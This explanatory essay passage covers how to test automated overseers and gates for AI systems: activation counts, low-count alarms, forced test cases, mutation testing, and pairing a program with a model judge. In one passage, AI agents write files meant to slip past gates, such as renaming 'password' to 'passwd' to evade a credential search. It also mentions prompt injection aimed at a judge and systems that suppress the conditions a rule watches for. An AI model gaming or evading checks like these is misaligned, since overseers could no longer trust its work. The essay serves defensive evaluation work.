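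A failed assertion gives the engineer a trace showing how it failed, but there is no trace when a formal tool finds that a condition is unreachable. ZipCPU (2022), a blog on chip design, recommends covering the intermediate steps to find where the path breaks. If the dose rule's count is zero, the company could likewise count the conversations that loaded, those that mention a medicine, and those that ask for an amount. If thousands mention a medicine but none seems to ask for an amount, the fault is probably in how the overseer recognises such questions.

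A rule can have a large count and still be untested in some situations. In one of the handbook's examples, a "ready" signal may follow a request after one to five clock cycles. The total would be the same if every signal came after one cycle, so the handbook recommends a separate count for each delay that matters. For the dose rule, the company could separately count cases where users identify a medicine by name, by colour or in another language.

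QuickCheck, a testing tool for the programming language Haskell, counts the inputs that meet a rule's condition as part of the test. It generates random inputs, discards those that don't meet the condition, and by default looks for 100 that do. If it discards too many, it stops and reports how many tests it completed, and the rule doesn't pass.

Discarding inputs can also leave an unrepresentative set of tests. Suppose the rule is that inserting a number in the right place in a sorted list leaves the list sorted. A random list of five different numbers is sorted with probability 1/120, but a list of one number is always sorted. Most of the remaining tests will therefore use very short lists. A programmer can require a minimum share of longer lists, and QuickCheck can fail the test if the share is clearly too low.

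### Rules that never fired in SOCpilot

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) reports activation for an AI system, and the results depend heavily on what is counted. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each drafted plans for responding to 200 real security incidents at a financial institution, once with the policy in the prompt and once without. A program then checked all 800 plans against four rules.

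The program found 466 violations, all of them of two rules that require approval for an action. Barbieri and colleagues describe the other two rules as inactive. By this they mean that the program never had to make a repair under those rules, which isn't the same as the rules never applying. Their published totals make it possible to work out roughly how often each rule applied:

| Rule | Plans to which it applied | Plans that broke it |
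|---|---|---|
| Isolate the machine if the evidence shows a certain kind of remote-control attack | 0 | 0 |
| Collect forensic evidence before restoring a machine | 431 | 0 |
| Get approval before restoring a machine | 431 | 431 |
| Get approval before isolating a machine | About 756 | 35 |

No incident contained evidence of the attack mentioned in the first rule, so all 800 passes on that rule were vacuous. The second rule, by contrast, was tested in the 431 plans where the models proposed restoring a machine. The program found no violations of it, so the models must have put evidence collection before restoration in all 431.

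The figure of 756 comes from a comparison with human analysts, who isolated a machine in 191 incidents. With four plans per incident, that gives 764 plans. The models left out isolation in 43 of those plans and proposed it in 35 plans for other incidents, and 764 − 43 + 35 = 756.

Every plan to restore a machine broke the third rule because the released data contained no approvals for that action. The 431 violations therefore measure how often the models planned to restore a machine, and don't show whether they would have sought approval.

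The human analysts had no violations in 200 incidents, but this is weak evidence that people comply better. Their records contained no task that counted as restoring a machine, so the second and third rules never applied. For the fourth rule, the approvals came from the table the researchers used to translate tasks into actions, not from approval logs.

A count also needs evidence that the counted events took place. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a log of an agent that exited immediately each time because a setting was missing. The agent never attempted the task, but in the log it appeared to have used up all its attempts and failed.

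### When a low count should raise an alarm

Suppose a rule should apply to 5% of cases, and an overseer examines 10,000. If every case has the same 5% chance of triggering the rule, independently of the others, the expected count is 500, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 22.

A count of 50 would be more than 20 standard deviations too low, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The overseer may be failing to detect the condition, the log may be incomplete, users may have changed what they ask about, or the system may be keeping the condition from arising. The count doesn't show which, so somebody has to read a sample of cases.

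Real cases are rarely independent. One user may ask several questions about the same medicine, and a news story may prompt hundreds of people to ask about it. If cases come in groups of 20, and the correlation between any two in a group is 0.5, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times as large and the standard deviation rises to about 71. A count of 50 is still more than six standard deviations below the expected 500, but a count of 420, which would be alarming if cases were independent, is only about one below.

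The expected rate is uncertain too. If people read 1,000 conversations and find that the rule applies to 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%, so the expected count in 10,000 cases could be anywhere from about 360 to 640. The company shouldn't replace this human review with the overseer's own past counts, because the expected and actual counts would then both omit any type of question that the overseer has always missed.

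The alarm works best for common rules and large drops. The dose rule applies to one conversation in 200, so the expected count in 10,000 is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. An overseer that missed a fifth of dose questions would report 40, a drop that could easily happen by chance. If it also wrongly applied the rule to ten other conversations, the count would be 50.

The method needs only a count and an occasional labelled sample. False alarms should be manageable. With 50 rules checked weekly and an alarm at three standard deviations below the expected count, chance alone would cause three or four alarms a year.

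### Tests that force the condition

An overseer doesn't have to wait for a rule to apply. Bacchiani recommends tests that force the condition to occur, and for a rule about conversations this only requires writing some. Three conversations test different parts of the dose rule:

| Case | Conversation | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | The user asks, "How many of the white 500s can I have before bed?" The answer is "two", with no advice to check with a clinician. | Broken |
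| Compliance | The user asks the same question. The answer also advises checking with a pharmacist. | Kept |
| Near miss | The user asks how many tablets come in a packet. The answer is "sixteen", with no advice. | Not applicable |

The violation exposes an overseer that doesn't recognize the dose question or doesn't notice that the advice is missing. The compliant answer exposes an overseer that rejects good answers, and the near miss exposes one that treats any question about tablets and numbers as a dose question. The near miss has to omit the advice, because if the advice were included, an overseer that wrongly applied the rule would still pass the answer.

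These tests work fully only if the overseer reports separately whether each rule applies. If "pass" and "fail" are the only verdicts, an overseer that never applies any rule gets the second and third cases right.

Barbieri and colleagues ran a check of this kind alongside their main study. They wrote 18 candidate rules for the same 200 incidents, using a larger set of 14 actions, and 17 of them were activated. This shows that their program can carry out types of repair that the 800 plans never called for, but not whether the models would follow those rules.

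Ravindran and Deochake tested their tool-screening policy on 20 scenarios, including some the system should block and some it should allow. A logic program, a hand-written program and a language model with the full policy in its prompt each got all 20 right. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so they regard this as evidence that the systems match the intended policy, not that the policy is ready for real use.

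Ravindran and Deochake's tests with weakened policies are more informative. When they removed the hand-written program's rules about combinations of actions, it still got all 12 single-action scenarios right but wrongly allowed four of the eight with several actions. Those four scenarios therefore test the removed rules. Anyone with a set of tests can do the same for each rule. If removing a rule changes no result, either no test depends on it or another rule duplicates it. Ravindran and Deochake leave such systematic tests, and scenarios written by independent authors, to future work.

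Forced tests can also run alongside real work. One script by Bhardwaj and colleagues reports no results until it has completed two control runs, one that should succeed and one that should stall. A company could add a known violation and a known compliant answer to every batch of conversations. If these were loaded the same way as the rest, their absence from the results would also show that a log had failed to load.

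The main drawback is the number of test cases. Fifty rules need at least 150, and each exception needs more. Catching a single violation also shows only that the overseer can recognise the condition in one wording. Even if it recognised all 30 of 30 different wordings, its true miss rate could be almost 10%, and possibly higher if those wordings don't resemble what real users write.

### Damaging good work on purpose

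Bhardwaj and colleagues used a form of *mutation testing* to find faulty gates and measure how often the gates accepted defective work. They took files that the gates had accepted and altered them in ways meant to defeat each task's purpose.

They made 171 of these mutants mechanically, by emptying a file, filling it with blank space or replacing its contents with filler text. Five AI agents wrote another 38 after reading the purpose of each task but not the gate's code. These were subtler. One renamed "password" to "passwd" to get past a search for exposed credentials, and another specified a software package version that had never existed.

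The mutants exposed many faults in the gates, which the researchers repaired. The repaired gates then rejected all 209 mutants, so the 95% upper limit on the false-accept rate was 1.8%. They also accepted all 62 files with harmless changes, so they weren't simply rejecting everything.

The researchers then left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of damage, which removed a file's content but kept its structure. Documents kept their headings with no text under them, data files kept their fields without values, and programs kept their functions but no longer did anything.

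| | Original mutants, after repairs | New mutants, before further repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Defective files accepted | 0 of 209 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
| Sound files rejected | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |

The first result was misleading for two reasons. The researchers had used the same mutants to find the faults and to measure the repaired gates, so a score of zero showed mainly that they had fixed the faults they could find with those mutants. The mechanical mutants were also less varied than a reader might expect from their number, since all three operations destroy the whole file. The upper limit of 1.8% allows for chance in a sample of similar mutants, but it does not cover other kinds of damage.

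A gate for emergency instructions had accepted a document with all seven required headings and no text, so the researchers changed it to require text under each heading. They left the same fault in three other gates, including one for data-processing agreements. The original tests emptied the whole file, which removed the headings too, so all four gates passed. The remaining three faults showed up only when the researchers tested the gates with the new mutants.

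The labels also need checking. The gates accepted 21 of 67 new mutants, but the researchers read all 21 cases, found that the gate was right to accept seven, and dropped those seven from the calculation. For example, one gate requires that no test contain a fixed delay, and emptying every test removes the delays.

Testers often discard mutants that are equivalent to the original, since no check could be expected to reject them. If they assumed that every mutant the gate accepted was equivalent, they would discard every false accept, and the measured false-accept rate would always be zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided this by labelling each mutant according to the change made, before running the gate.

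The 23.3% isn't a general error rate either, because nobody knows how often real agents produce files with structure but no content. Once the researchers repair the gates, the new mutants will also expose few faults, so measuring again will require a different kind of damage. Even that could miss faults outside the gates. Both sets of mutants alter the agent's files, so neither can reveal a harness that relies on a value supplied by the thing it is checking.

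To test the dose rule's requirement, a tester could mutate a good answer by deleting the advice or changing it to "there's no need to ask a pharmacist". To test the applicability condition, the tester has to change the question, for example by replacing "ibuprofen" with "the white 500s". The rule still applies, so an overseer that switches to "not applicable" has made a mistake.

### Requiring a model and a program to agree

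A program can reliably check that an answer contains the word "pharmacist", but it may accept "there's no need to ask a pharmacist". A model judge would probably notice the difference, but it can make other mistakes, and a user or agent may be able to persuade it. An overseer can use both and pass only the answers that both accept.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove what this does to the error rates. Let α be the share of defective work that a check accepts and β the share of sound work that it rejects. For a program and a judge that must both accept,

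α(both) ≤ α(program) and β(both) ≥ β(program).

Any defective item that passes both checks must have passed the program, so adding the judge can't create a false accept. Any sound item that the program rejects still fails, so adding the judge can't remove a false reject. This is true however bad the judge is. It also limits *prompt injection*, in which the work contains instructions to the judge, because an attacker who gets the judge to accept still has to satisfy the program.

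Suppose the program accepts 10% of defective work and rejects 1% of sound work, while the judge accepts 30% and rejects 5%. If their errors are independent, the combination accepts 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of defective work and rejects 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 6% of sound work. If the judge accepts every defective item that the program accepts, the combination still accepts 10% of defective work.

The guarantee covers the share of defective work that is accepted, but the share of accepted work that is defective can still rise. Suppose an agent produces 500 sound answers and 500 defective ones. The program accepts all the sound answers and 50 of the defective ones, so 50 of 550 accepted answers, or 9%, are defective. If a poor judge is added that rejects half of the sound answers and none of the defective ones, the combination accepts 250 sound answers and the same 50 defective ones, and the defective share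 of accepted answers rises to 17%.

If an agent can try again after each rejection, a judge that rejects sound work gives the agent more chances to submit defective work that passes. Developers who add a judge therefore need to measure false rejects too.

For conditional rules, "not applicable" lets an answer through just as "kept" does, so both checks should have to agree that a rule doesn't apply. If either a list of medicine names or the judge detects a dose question, the overseer should check for the advice. This can only reduce the number of missed dose questions, but it can increase the number of conversations to which the overseer wrongly applies the rule.

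The other drawback is that someone has to write the program. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that many requirements that seem to need judgement can be turned into mechanical checks, but some of these checks are crude. One counts prose as readable if its sentences average no more than 25 words, and plenty of unreadable prose would pass.

### Which method exposes which failure

No single method covers every way a rule can go untested. The table includes some remedies from formal verification, access control and reinforcement learning.

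| Failure | Methods that expose or prevent it | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer examined nothing | A verdict of "unable to determine" that blocks approval; a required minimum amount of material | Material that keeps its structure but has lost its content |
| The rule never applied | An activation count | Whether the system would have kept the rule |
| The overseer missed the condition | An alarm for low counts; violations in varied wording; changes to the question | Rare rules and wordings that nobody tried |
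| The overseer applied the rule too widely | Near misses | Confusions that the tester didn't think of |
| The overseer missed the violation | Mutants of good answers; a program and a judge that must both accept | Kinds of damage that neither check detects |
| No rule covered the situation | Refusing by default | Harmless requests that the system refuses |
| The system prevented the condition or created an exception | A requirement to keep the condition possible; responsibility for exceptions the system brings about | Effects that the designer left out of the model |

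Researchers have tried some of these methods on language models that act as overseers. In Ravindran and Deochake's study, the model judged all 20 forced scenarios correctly with the full policy but only 15 with a weakened prompt. That test was easier than reading raw conversations, because the model received a prepared list of facts about each tool. *MetaRubric* used a form of mutation testing by deleting required content from answers, and its judges often failed to detect the deletions.

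The evidence for the other methods comes mostly from ordinary programs. Barbieri and colleagues counted activations with a program that applies fixed rules, so their study doesn't show how well such counts would reveal that a language model misreads conditions. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved their result about combined checks without measuring a model judge, and no gate in their catalogue uses one. They also haven't repaired a model judge using one set of mutants and then tested it on another, so it is unknown whether its score would worsen as much as theirs did.
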